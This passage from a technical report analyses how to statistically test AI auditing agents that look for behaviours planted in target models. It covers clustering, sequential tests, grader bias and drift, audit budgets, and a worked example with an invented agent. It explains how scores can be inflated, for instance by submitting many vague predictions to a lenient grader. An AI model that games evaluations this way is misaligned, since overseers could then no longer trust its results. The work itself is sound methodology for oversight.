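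Petri's transcripts had this effect on the AuditBench investigator. As described earlier, successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for deference to users, a gain of 37.5 points, and fell from 60 to 37 for animal welfare, a loss of 36. If the runs were independent, chance would give each difference a standard deviation of 7 or 8 points. Over all 14 behaviours, the success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Variation between behaviours far beyond what chance allows is a sign that a tester cannot count every run as a separate observation.

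Suppose a candidate is no better on average, and a developer runs 16 pairs on each of many targets, then applies an ordinary 5% test that treats all the pairs as independent. The false acceptance rate depends on the ρ of the difference.

| ρ of the difference | Design effect | What 16 pairs are worth | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24% |
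| 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.9 | 29% |

### How a sequential test goes wrong

Like reused targets, repeated runs on one behaviour can void Shawn's guarantee for PACE by making the result of the next discordant pair predictable. If the candidate has won ten times in a row on one behaviour, the tester has good reason to expect an eleventh win, even if the candidate does badly on other behaviours.

Suppose a candidate wins 80% of discordant pairs on half of all possible behaviours and 20% on the other half, so it is no better overall. A tester picks one target at random and audits it repeatedly until PACE reaches a decision or there are 40 discordant pairs. PACE accepts the candidate almost half the time, because it nearly always accepts when the target has a behaviour on which the candidate wins 80% of discordant pairs.

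Mixing all 14 behaviours in random order helps, but not enough. If the developer drew the 14 at random, there is about a 40% chance that at least eight of them suit the candidate. The candidate is then better on these 14, and a test with adaptive bets and enough runs will accept it. More runs make this mistake more likely, because they measure more precisely an advantage that came from the random draw.

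Clustering therefore invalidates a claim about new behaviours, but it does not invalidate a claim about the fixed pool as long as the tester draws the target for each pair at random and starts each run fresh.

### One bet per behaviour

To test a claim about new behaviours, the tester can combine all the runs on a behaviour into one number and bet once on that number:

1. Put the behaviours in random order.
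2. Run a fixed number of pairs on each behaviour's targets.
3. Subtract the incumbent's success rate on that behaviour from the candidate's to get D.
4. Multiply the total by 1 + λD, having chosen λ before seeing any results for that behaviour.

If the developer sampled the behaviours at random and the candidate is no better on average, each D has an expected value of at most zero. The total is then an e-process, however strongly the runs within a behaviour depend on each other. The tester must fix the number of runs in advance, because moving on whenever the candidate was ahead would inflate D.

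In the Petri example, betting on every run would give about 30 wins and 6 losses on deference to users and raise PACE's total to about 3,000. The gate would accept the change before reaching the animal welfare targets. With one bet per behaviour and λ = 0.5, the total rises to 1.19 after the first behaviour and falls to 0.97 after the second.

This greatly reduces the test's power. Even if a candidate gained 22.5 points on all 14 behaviours, betting the full stake each time would bring the total to only 17, so the number of distinct behaviours limits what the test can show. A tester can instead score each behaviour as a win or a loss, and then eight straight wins are enough for PACE. But this supports a different claim, that the candidate does better on most behaviours, and a few large losses could still outweigh many small gains.

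The usual alternative for a fixed-size test is to correct the standard error for clustering, but this correction is unreliable with so few behaviours. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, reports that tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12% when there are only 11 to 20 clusters. A tester also cannot enter the "effective" number of runs into an exact test, because that number only approximates the variance and is not a real count of trials (Kaur, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 2026).

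The same problem can arise inside a run. Kaur counts an auditor's hundred messages as one trial if each message responds to the previous answer. Published results often leave the unit of counting unclear. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four flagged cases out of 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times, so readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

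### A grader that errs equally for both versions

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. If both are 90%, a true success rate p becomes an observed rate of

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The AuditBench rates of 35.5% and 58% would become 38.4% and 56.4%, so a true gain of 22.5 points would look like 18. The observed difference is always 80% of the true one. Since the required number of audits grows with the inverse square of the difference, it rises by a factor of about 1/0.8², or 1.56. A test that needed 90 audits with a perfect grader would need about 140.

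If the versions are equally good, the grader gives them equal average scores, so a test for any gain stays valid and only loses power. If the test uses a margin, whether it stays valid depends on the claim being tested.

| Claim, tested on the grader's scores | What the test really requires | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any gain | A true gain above 0 | Less power |
| A gain of at least 5 points | A true gain of at least 6.25 points | Stricter than intended |
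| No loss beyond 2 points | No true loss beyond 2.5 points | Not valid |

A non-inferiority test can therefore accept harmful changes too often, even with an impartial grader. A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for this by shrinking the tolerance to 1.6 points.

An imperfect grader also distorts absolute rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it overstates low rates and understates high ones. If the true rate of false alarms on clean models were 2%, the measured rate would be 11.6%.

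Asking the same grader again does little to reduce its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an answer by one model were worth only one to two independent ratings. Detecting the errors requires comparing a random sample of the grader's decisions with careful human ones.

### A grader that favours one version

The problem is worse when the grader's errors differ between the versions. AuditBench instructs its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to reject vague matches, but an agent may submit up to ten predictions, and the grader could misjudge any of them.

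Suppose the grader has a 2% chance of accepting each wrong prediction, independently of the others. The incumbent lists three predictions, the candidate lists ten broader ones, and both find the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. A failed audit then gets undeserved credit 5.9% of the time with three predictions and 18.3% with ten. This raises the observed success rates to 39.3% for the incumbent and 47.3% for the candidate, a false gain of 8 points. With the best fixed bet, the candidate would pass after about 460 pairs.

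A grader whose errors favor one version makes the test invalid, and neither more runs nor a stricter error level fixes this. Two warning signs are scores that rise while the reports become longer or vaguer, and grades that differ from human judgments more often for one version than for the other.

An easy check is to have the grader compare each report with a behaviour that the target clearly does not have. Every match is false, so each version's match rate measures how much undeserved credit it receives. The developer should also allow both versions the same number of predictions and hide from the grader which version wrote each report.

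### Valid tests with an imperfect grader

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit, allowing for the grader's errors. People label a small set of answers to estimate how often the grader flags real failures (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it flags good answers (the false positive rate, FPR). The grader then labels a much larger set on its own.

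The test first translates the limit L into the grader's terms:

L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L.

It then lowers L′ to allow for chance, both in the large set and in the two estimated error rates. The model passes if the grader flags a share of answers below this lowered value.

Suppose the limit is 25% and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. There are 10,000 answers with grader labels and 100 with human labels, and 25 of those 100 are failures. L′ is 30%, and the allowance for chance lowers it to about 25%, so the model passes only if its estimated true failure rate is below about 19%. A test with only the 100 human labels would require an estimate below about 18%, so the 10,000 grader labels help little. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the grader, which only more human labels can reduce.

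In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, the method kept false certifications at about the intended 5%. The guarantee is only approximate, and the error can exceed 5%, though the excess shrinks as both sets grow. The approximation may fail with very few human labels or very rare failures. The method uses a sample size fixed in advance and tests one model against a limit. To compare two auditing agents, a developer would have to measure the grader's error rates separately for each version.

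Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, contrast such corrections with a second approach, prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct the grader's average directly. Feng and colleagues found it usually more powerful than their own method. It also works with betting. Let g be the grader's score for a pair, again 1, −1 or 0. A random draw selects a quarter of the pairs, for which people supply their own score h. The tester uses

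- g for a pair that people did not check
- g + 4(h − g) for a pair that they did.

Averaged over the draw, this value equals the human score, no matter how poor the grader is or which version it favours. The tester can then bet as in the earlier test with a margin. The test again loses power, because a single value can now be as low as −7, so the stake must stay below 1/7 to keep the total from reaching zero.

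### When conditions change during the test

The agent's underlying model, the grader and the target can all change during a test. If the incumbent's runs all come first, any such change looks like a difference between the versions, as it would in a comparison with an old score.

To keep changing conditions from favoring one version, both should run on the same target at about the same time, in random order. A change that affects both equally then creates no false gain, though it may reduce statistical power. Every parallel batch should also include both versions, because runs launched together have similar results. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) names shared infrastructure as a likely reason for the similarity. Mustahsan and colleagues, for instance, counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a wrong answer, so a slow server would have made an agent look weaker.

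Running both versions concurrently does not protect the comparison from a change that helps only one of them. If the candidate works well with the old model but not with the new one, it may pass because of its wins with the old model. A candidate that was never better under any of the conditions still has at most a 5% chance of passing. To claim that the candidate is better under present conditions, the tester needs a new test after the change, with its own share of the error budget.

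Freezing versions prevents many of these problems. Freezing the grader's instructions matters as much as freezing the models, because even small edits to the instructions can change an evaluation's conclusion, according to *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*. Sometimes a target has to change anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues found the AuditBench fault that made some targets write the user's next message in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked. Retraining cut the rate in the worst target from 66.3% to 0.6% of responses on a special test, and rerunning every experiment afterwards avoided mixing results from the old and new targets.

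Hosted models can also change without notice, so the tester needs to repeat a fixed set of anchor cases throughout the test. Rerunning the incumbent on a few known targets can reveal a change in the agent's model or in a target. Regrading old reports can reveal a change in the grader, since the reports stay the same.

### Separating grader drift from real change

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns regrading into an anytime-valid test. The test is for a company that monitors an AI product with a language model as grader and wants to know whether a falling score means a worse product or a harsher grader. One e-process tracks the product's scores, and a second tracks the gap between the grader's scores and fixed human scores on a set of anchor answers. A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so an alarm from the second e-process points to a change in the grader.

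If only the product alarm goes off, the verdict is that the product changed. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set waiting period after the product alarm, the verdict is that the grader changed. There is then no verdict on the product, because the grader that scored it was unreliable.

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. The grader rescored one of 200 anchors after every five items.

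| Change in the grader | Result for chatbot answers | Result for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | False alarm in 3% of streams | False alarm in 3% |
| New model version, slightly more lenient | Detected in 60 of 60 | Detected in 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions, wait of 50 items | Product blamed in 29 of 120 | Product blamed in 5 of 120 |
| Stricter instructions, wait of 300 items | Product blamed in 10 of 120 | Product blamed in 0 of 120 |

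Repeating an ordinary significance test on the same anchors, another case of peeking, gave false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries. But the e-process works poorly with too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, it detected the lenient version in only 4 of 60 streams for each kind of text. In another experiment with so few anchors, Li made the grader artificially harsher, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 streams of chatbot answers.

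A change in the grader can also take too long to detect in a short audit test. Detecting the lenient grader took about 500 items, or about 100 rescored anchors, while a test of two auditing agents may end after 45 pairs. But grading a stored report costs far less than running a new audit, so a developer can regrade the whole anchor set after each batch and again before accepting a candidate. If the grader has changed, the developer can regrade every report from both agents with one frozen grader and recalculate the total in the original order.

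The anchors should include reports from both versions, since a new grader may treat their styles differently. But the anchors reveal only changes in grading from the starting point. A grader that has favoured the candidate's longer reports from the beginning will not set off the alarm, so the developer still needs the comparison with human decisions.

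## How many audits a decision needs

The number of audits needed depends mostly on how large a gain the developer wants to detect and on whether the claim covers only the targets in the pool or also new behaviours. AuditBench, which has four targets for each of its 14 behaviours, provides realistic figures for both cases. Sheshadri and colleagues tested its investigator, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, with 13 sets of tools and ran 896 audits with each set.

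The table lists some of the success rates. The last column shows how many matched pairs a fixed-size test would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from the plain agent, assuming independent pairs and a one-sided 5% error level.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate | Difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | | |
| Batches of text completions | 58.0% | +22.5 points | 60 |
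| Batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% | +17.7 points | 95 |
| Batches of replies with a forced opening | 51.6% | +16.1 points | 115 |
| Replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 points | 145 |
| Petri's transcripts | 30.9% | −4.6 points | 1,300 |
| Weakest tool that samples one text at a time | 34.5% | −1.0 point | 28,000 |

Running both versions on all of AuditBench, 16 times per target, gives 896 pairs. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 5.7 points on these targets, so it would usually settle the first four comparisons but not the last two.

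### Independent pairs

Suppose a candidate raises the success rate from 35.5% to 40.5%. The calculation for a fixed-size test goes as follows:

1. The candidate wins 0.405 × 0.645 = 26.1% of pairs and loses 0.355 × 0.595 = 21.1%.
2. About 47.2% of pairs are therefore discordant, and the candidate wins 55.3% of those.
3. The test needs (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.497)² / 0.0529² = 550 discordant pairs.
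4. Dividing 550 by 0.472 gives about 1,165 pairs, or 2,330 audits.

In the third step, 1.645 corresponds to a 5% error level and 0.842 to 80% power. The standard deviation of a single discordant result is 0.5 without the gain and 0.497 with it, and 0.0529 is the distance between the candidate's win share and one half.

The next table repeats this for other gains and adds two sequential tests. The SPRT columns show the case where the developer planned for exactly the true gain. The betting test is an e-process with a threshold of 20 and the best fixed stake for each gain.

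| True gain | Fixed-size test | SPRT, average | Betting test, average with no maximum | Betting test, maximum for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 points | 60 pairs | 38 | 60 | 90 |
| 10 points | 300 | 185 | 290 | 430 |
| 5 points | 1,165 | 720 | 1,130 | 1,650 |
| 2 points | 7,200 | 4,400 | 6,900 | 10,000 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The SPRT's averages of 38 and 720 pairs leave out the overshoot at the end of a test, which raises them to about 45 and 750. Differences in difficulty between targets reduce the number of pairs needed. In the earlier example with half easy and half hard targets, the fixed-size test for the 22.5-point gain would need about 41 pairs instead of 60.

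A developer who plans for the average number of pairs will often run out before the test reaches a decision. With a true gain of 5 points, roughly one SPRT in six needs more than the fixed-size test's 1,165 pairs, and one in 20 needs more than about 1,800. For the same gain, a betting test capped at 1,650 pairs uses about 960 on average.

Useless candidates may add more to the total number of pairs, because a development loop can produce many of them. The SPRT for a 5-point gain rejects a useless candidate after about 520 pairs on average. The capped betting test nearly always runs to its maximum on these candidates, unless the developer adds a rule for giving up. If one candidate in ten has the 5-point gain and the rest have no effect, the average number of pairs per candidate is about 540 with the SPRT, 1,165 with the fixed-size test and 1,550 with the capped betting test.

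Published audit experiments are often much smaller. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which examines how the material given to an auditor affects its audits, uses 20 runs for nearly every combination of auditor, target and material. *Distill to Detect* (2026) runs AuditBench's investigator 30 times on each model checkpoint. Starting from a 35.5% success rate, 20 pairs give 80% power only for gains of about 38 points or more, and 30 pairs only for gains of about 31 or more. These sizes can suit experiments that look for large effects or use finer measures than success and failure, such as the realism scores in *Audit tools of the trade*. But they are too small for a gate that has to detect the gains from ordinary revisions.

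### Claims about new behaviours

The figures so far apply to claims about the existing pool. Claims about behaviours outside it also depend on the number of distinct behaviours, as described earlier.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gain from one behaviour to the next. With K behaviours and unlimited runs on each, the average gain still has a standard error of τ/√K. The smallest gain that a 5% test can detect with 80% power is then

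2.49 × τ / √K,

where 2.49 is the sum of 1.645 and 0.842. If τ is 25 points, AuditBench's 14 behaviours can reveal only gains of about 17 points or more. Detecting a 5-point gain would take (2.49 × 25 / 5)², or about 155 behaviours.

The real spread across behaviours is uncertain, but AuditBench's results give a minimum for one change. In the earlier Petri example, the success rate rose by 37.5 points on one behaviour and fell by 36 on another. Since the overall rate fell by 4.6 points, the other 12 behaviours must have fallen by 5.5 points on average. Even if all 12 had fallen by the same amount, the standard deviation across the 14 behaviours would be about 14 points. The actual figure was probably larger, because the 12 behaviours are unlikely to have responded identically.

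The best tool's gains also vary widely. The plain agent already finds the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, so no tool can add more than about 6 percentage points there. On one target that is sceptical of AI regulation, batches of text completions raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 15 in 16.

A spread of 25 points is therefore a reasonable planning value, though nobody has measured the spread for a typical revision. With a spread of 14 points, AuditBench could reveal gains of 9 to 10 points, and detecting a 5-point gain would take about 50 behaviours.

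A later AuditBench result shows how much the type of claim matters. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the add-on and in 53% with the next-best tool, again with 16 runs per target. If only chance variation between runs counts, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is good evidence of a lead on those targets. Allowing for a spread of 25 points between behaviours raises the standard error to about 7 points, so the result is weak evidence about which tool would do better on new behaviours. The lead may also be smaller than 6 points, because the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' corrected results scores 58.0%. Checking this would require running the add-on on the corrected targets.

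The developer can test fewer behaviours by doing more runs on each, or vice versa. The following table is for a 5-point gain and a spread of 25 points, with the same total variance per pair as in the independent case.

| Pairs per behaviour | Behaviours needed | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,165 | 1,165 |
| 4 | 407 | 1,630 |
| 16 | 218 | 3,480 |
| 64 | 170 | 10,900 |
| Unlimited | 155 | Unlimited |

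Running one pair of audits per behaviour requires the fewest audits but over a thousand behaviours. Going from 16 pairs to 64 triples the number of audits and reduces the number of behaviours needed by only 48. If creating a behaviour costs as much as c pairs of audits, the total cost is lowest with about √(6.5c) pairs per behaviour, where 6.5 is the variance between pairs on the same behaviour divided by the variance between behaviours. So 16 pairs per behaviour is best when a new behaviour costs about as much as 40 pairs.

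With 16 pairs per target, AuditBench has 64 pairs per behaviour and 896 in total. Because of the design effect, those 896 pairs provide about as much information as 96 independent pairs for a claim about new behaviours. A developer who already has that many pairs will learn more from adding a few new behaviours than from running another 896 pairs on the same ones.

### Rare outcomes

Some requirements limit events that should almost never happen, such as an agent accusing a harmless model of sabotage. If the true rate is 0.1%, the probability of n runs without such an event is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 runs. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 runs in a row without such an event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

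| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no event | Runs needed if the plan allows one event |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,740 |

Sequential testing does not shorten a successful test of this kind, because each clean run is weak evidence. A bettor who stakes everything on each run being clean reaches a total of 20 after the same 2,995 runs, but loses everything at the first event. With half that stake, the test takes about 5,990 clean runs, but the bettor can survive an event. Each event halves the total, and making up the loss takes about 1,400 more clean runs. Sequential testing does save runs on a bad candidate, since the developer can stop once the events make success very unlikely.

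These audits also have to cover the models that the claim is about. Three thousand audits of one harmless model with no accusations show only that the agent rarely accuses that model. To show that the agent would accuse fewer than 5% of harmless models, a developer needs to draw 59 different models at random from the relevant population, audit each one once, and get no accusations.

Comparing two versions is harder than bounding one version's rate. Suppose both versions raise false alarms in 5% of runs on clean models, and the developer wants to rule out a rise of more than 2 points. For 80% power, each version needs

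2.49² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470 runs.

The number of pairs needed falls if both versions tend to raise false alarms on the same models, because fewer pairs are then discordant. If 3% of pairs are discordant instead of the 9.5% expected from independent runs, about 460 pairs are enough.

The same formula shows how many audits it takes to protect a class of behaviours against small losses. In each row below, the two versions are in fact equally good.

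| Requirement | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 5% rises by no more than 2 points | 1,470 |
| False-alarm rate of 5% rises by no more than 5 points | 235 |
| Success rate of 35.5% falls by no more than 2 points | 7,080 |
| Success rate of 35.5% falls by no more than 10 points | 285 |

The last two rows apply to each protected class separately. The earlier three-part gate tolerated a loss of only 2 points in each important class, which few developers could test. But a 10-point tolerance would let through a serious decline. This tradeoff is another reason to protect only a few broad classes. People can also read the transcripts of the most serious misses.

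### What the audits cost

AuditBench lets the investigator write about 25,000 tokens per run, which gives the totals below.

| Test | Audits | Tokens the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5-point gain, SPRT average including overshoot | 90 | 2.3 million |
| Two versions on all of AuditBench | 1,792 | 45 million |
| 5-point gain, fixed-size test | 2,330 | 58 million |
| False alarms up by no more than 2 points | 2,940 | 74 million |
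| One class down by no more than 2 points | 14,160 | 354 million |

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) cites a cost of $0.07 to $0.30 per hand for language models that play poker. At the same price per audit, the SPRT in the first row would cost $6 to $27, the fixed-size test for a 5-point gain $160 to $700, and the test in the last row $1,000 to $4,200. The comparison is rough, but writing 25,000 tokens at an assumed $5 per million would cost $0.125, which is within the per-hand range.

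The full cost would be higher because the token limit leaves out much of the computation. The investigator's model has to read the growing conversation as well as write its own part. Running the target also takes computation, and a single large batch call can collect 100 replies of up to 128 tokens each, for a total of up to 12,800 tokens. Preparing Petri's transcripts took about 318 conversations per target, or about 17,800 for the whole pool, and a second model judged each one. A developer who uses a stronger investigator or allows longer audits could easily pay many times more.

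### Ways to need fewer audits

The simplest way to reduce the number of audits is to test larger changes. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, ten iterations improved a coding agent by 7.3 points in total. If an auditing agent with a 35.5% success rate improved at the same pace, detecting a single step of 0.7 points would take about 58,000 pairs, while detecting the combined gain would take about 550. The developer could work on the ten changes freely using separate targets, then test them together as one candidate. However, the combined version can pass even if a few of its changes are useless or harmful, so this approach is better for deciding whether to release a version than for finding out which changes work.

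**Removing luck from the score.** *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for removing luck from poker results. After each random event with known probabilities, the method compares the estimated value of what happened with the average value of all possible outcomes, and subtracts the difference from the player's result. Suppose a player's position is worth 10 chips if the next card is a heart and −2 chips otherwise, and the chance of a heart is one quarter. The average is 1 chip, so the method subtracts 9 chips if a heart comes and adds 3 if not. These corrections average zero, so they don't favour anyone, even if the value estimates are poor. The method also corrects for the evaluated player's own random choices, and it cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

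Li and colleagues combined this method with confidence sequences so that a tester can stop at any time. In 71,439 hands from 15 language-model poker agents, the corrections reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Estimating an agent's winnings to within one big blind (a standard forced bet) took a median of 74 times as many hands without the corrections.

The 74-fold saving relies on an interval that is only approximately valid, and only in large samples. At a nominal 5% error rate, such intervals wrongly excluded the true value in 12.4% of tests with corrected scores. Corrected tests can stop after a few dozen hands, when a large-sample approximation is least reliable. With an interval designed to be exact in finite samples, the saving was only 1.37-fold.

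The exact interval gains little because it has to allow for the largest possible result. If every result lies between −B and B, its half-width after n hands cannot be below

4B ln(2/α) / n.

Li and colleagues set B to 200 big blinds, the most that a player can win or lose in one hand. The interval then needs at least 2,950 hands to reach a half-width of one big blind, however little the results vary. The 200-big-blind limit holds only for uncorrected results, because a long series of corrections can push a score past it. For Leduc, a much smaller poker game, they also proved a bound for the corrected scores, so the exact guarantee does hold there.

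Like a card game, an audit involves random choices, because language models sample their words. To use the method, a developer would need the probabilities of the alternatives at each corrected step and a way to estimate the chance of success from an unfinished audit. How accurate these estimates can be is an open question.

The exact version would have the same problem as in poker. With 20 corrections per pair, each worth up to 1 point on the −1 to 1 scale, B could be as large as 21. The interval would then need about 6,200 pairs to measure the gain to within 5 percentage points, compared with about 3,700 for the closed formula on uncorrected scores. A developer should therefore not expect a 74-fold saving in audits, and should check the false acceptance rate in simulations before relying on an approximate version.

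**Predicted scores.** Predicting a run's score beforehand can also reduce the variance, if the tester subtracts the difference between that prediction and the average prediction from the run's actual score. If predictions and results correlate at r, the remaining variance is 1 − r² of the original. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the number of pairs needed by 25%, and 0.9 cuts it by 81%. A 54-fold reduction like the one in poker requires a correlation of 0.99. BranchCert's predictions from earlier scores cut the number of runs by about a sixth.

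Predictions could come from a quick check on an auditing tool, like the two that Sheshadri and colleagues used during development. In one, a model reads the tool's output in a single prompt and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a grader judges each piece of output separately, and the tool passes on a target if at least 10% of the pieces are strong evidence of the behaviour.

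Neither check can replace full audits, because an agent may not use the evidence that a tool provides. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never called it. One target becomes more and more cheerful during a conversation, and Petri's summaries described this pattern directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery. A developer can still use these checks to discard weak ideas before running full audits.

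**Labelling only disagreements.** Sometimes most of the work is finding out which version was right. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) presents a test for updates to models such as classifiers. As in McNemar's test, cases on which the two versions agree do not affect the comparison, so people need to label only the disagreements.

The test first tracks the share of cases on which the two versions disagree, which needs no labels. If that share is certainly below the tolerated loss, the update is safe, because the new version cannot have lost more cases than that. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and a confidence sequence tracks the loss.

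In trials with 785 pairs of old and new models, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. The updates that did need labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled randomly chosen cases. This gap widens as the versions disagree less often. If they disagree on 10% of cases, random labelling needs about ten times as many labels.

This method reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of runs, because both versions still have to process every case. It would save little in AuditBench, where the developer planted the behaviours and already knows the answers. It could help with real models, where nobody knows the answers in advance and each label might require a long expert investigation. Both versions would audit every model and return a verdict, such as "suspicious" or "clean", and experts would investigate only the models on which the two verdicts differ.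 The verdicts have to come from a fixed list, because Balachandran's guarantee does not cover free-form reports that another model grades.

The stage without labels will rarely be enough for audits. If two versions agreed on 149 models in a row, the developer could rule out a loss of more than 2 points without any labels. But audit results vary so much that two runs of the same agent often give different results. With a success rate of 35.5%, two runs on equally difficult targets differ about 46% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 5% on clean models, they differ 9.5% of the time, still far above a 2-point tolerance. Pooling several runs into each verdict would make verdicts more stable, but each one would then require several audits.

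## A worked series of acceptance decisions

Plumb is an invented investigator agent. Its developer tests six changed versions, one per generation. The results are also invented, so this section can list the true effect of each change, which a real developer never sees, beside the test result. A reader can check every e-value with a calculator, using the wins and losses shown.

### The rules and the ledger

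Plumb's original version finds the hidden behaviour in 35% of runs. Before generation 1, the developer writes down these rules:

- A candidate must have a higher success rate than the incumbent, with a margin of zero.
- Its false-alarm rate on a fixed list of 60 clean models may rise by less than 5 points.
- There are 1,500 target models, each with a different behaviour. The developer uses 100 for development, reserves 200 for each generation's test and seals the last 200.
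- Each target gets one matched pair of runs, so a test has at most 200 pairs. The false-alarm test has at most 400 pairs, each on a clean model drawn at random from the list.
- One model with fixed instructions grades every report. Before accepting a candidate, the developer has it regrade 100 old reports to check that it has not changed.
- The whole series has an error budget of 5%, divided by the shrinking schedule described earlier.
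- A test ends early if the evidence falls below 0.02.

Assuming 1,500 different behaviours is generous, since AuditBench has 14. With AuditBench alone, the same steps would support a claim only about its 56 targets.

The developer also chooses a bet λ before each test. After W wins and L losses, the evidence is (1 + λ)^W × (1 − λ)^L, and ties leave it unchanged.

| Generation | Change | True gain | Wins | Losses | λ | Final evidence | Needed | Decision |
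|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds a text-completion tool | 20 points | 20 | 6 | 0.4 | 39.0 | 32.9 | Accept |
| 2 | Lists more hypotheses at the start | 0 | 26 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.018 | 132 | Drop |
| 3 | Rereads its notes before reporting | 8 points | 57 | 40 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 296 | Undecided |
| 4 | Adds a tool that reads the target's internal activity | 20 points | 42 | 15 | 0.4 | 645 | 526 | Reject for false alarms |
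| 5 | Asks more follow-up questions | 5 points | 45 | 16 | 0.4 | 1,062 | 822 | Void |
| 6 | Combines changes 3 and 5 with a repaired change 4 | 22 points | 47 | 17 | 0.4 | 1,249 | 1,184 | Accept |

**Generation 1** is a clear gain. The test passes the threshold after 50 pairs, 24 of them ties, with a value of 1.4²⁰ × 0.6⁶ = 836.7 × 0.04666 = 39.0.

The candidate then has to pass the false-alarm test at the same error level, and three candidates reach this stage. The test is a non-inferiority bet with a tolerance of 5 points and a stake of 0.6. Each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.03 if both versions give the same result, by 1.63 if only the incumbent raises a false alarm, and by 0.43 if only the candidate does.

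| Generation | Same result | Only incumbent errs | Only candidate errs | Final evidence | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 4 | 3 | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 69 | 2 | 9 | 0.010 | 526 |
| 6 | 300 | 5 | 5 | 1,201 | 1,184 |

The first candidate, whose true success rate is 55%, passes and becomes the incumbent. The developer runs it again on new targets in generation 2, because the results that got it accepted are probably inflated. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires new reference data after every adoption.

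**Generation 2** is a useless change that starts well. It wins 12 of the first 15 discordant pairs (p = 0.018), so an ordinary 5% test planned for 15 pairs would accept it. The evidence at that point is 1.4¹² × 0.6³ = 12.2, far below 132. The lead then disappears, and after 103 pairs the evidence is below 0.02.

Dropping the candidate at this point is unlikely to discard a large improvement. With λ = 0.4, a candidate whose true win rate on discordant pairs is 70% has at most a 2% chance of ever falling below 0.02. A candidate with a small gain could easily fall that low.

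**Generation 3** is a real but small improvement. The developer expects a small gain and chooses a smaller bet, but the evidence is only 4.3 after all 200 pairs.

**Generation 4** finds more hidden behaviours but also wrongly flags more harmless models. It easily passes the main test, so a gate that tested only the success rate would have accepted it. On the clean models, however, it raises nine false alarms that the incumbent does not, while the incumbent raises two that Generation 4 does not, and the developer stops after 80 pairs.

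**Generation 5** appears to pass, with evidence of 1,062. Before starting on the clean models, the developer regrades the old reports and finds that the grader now accepts 14 vague answers that it used to reject. The provider had updated the grader's underlying model during the test. This candidate writes longer reports than the incumbent, so a lenient grader probably favours it.

*Designer-RSI* (2026), on a self-improving graphic design agent, runs both versions side by side in matched batches because its grader's absolute scores drift between runs. Matched batches do not help when the drift favours one version. Cai and colleagues' guarantee requires the grader's model version, prompt template and sampling temperature to stay fixed.

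The developer could have made the test valid by having one frozen grader mark every report again, but it had kept only the marks, so the evidence is void. The error level for generation 5 is still spent because the developer has seen the results. If voiding a test restored its error level, the developer could void any disappointing test and repeat it without using any more error level.

**Generation 6** passes both tests and becomes the incumbent. The six generations took 736 pairs of audits on planted targets and 535 on clean models, or 2,542 audits in total. They used about 4.5 of the 5 percentage points in the error budget, leaving less than half a point for all later generations.

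### After an undecided test

After generation 3, the developer has a candidate that may well be better, but the evidence is too weak to accept it. The default is to keep the incumbent, as BranchCert does when its budget runs out. The gate in *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), designed for agents that edit their own written instructions, does the same. The developer can stop there or take one of three further steps.

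| Next step | Evidence starts at | Needed | Guarantee kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume the same test on unused targets | 4.3 | 296 | Yes |
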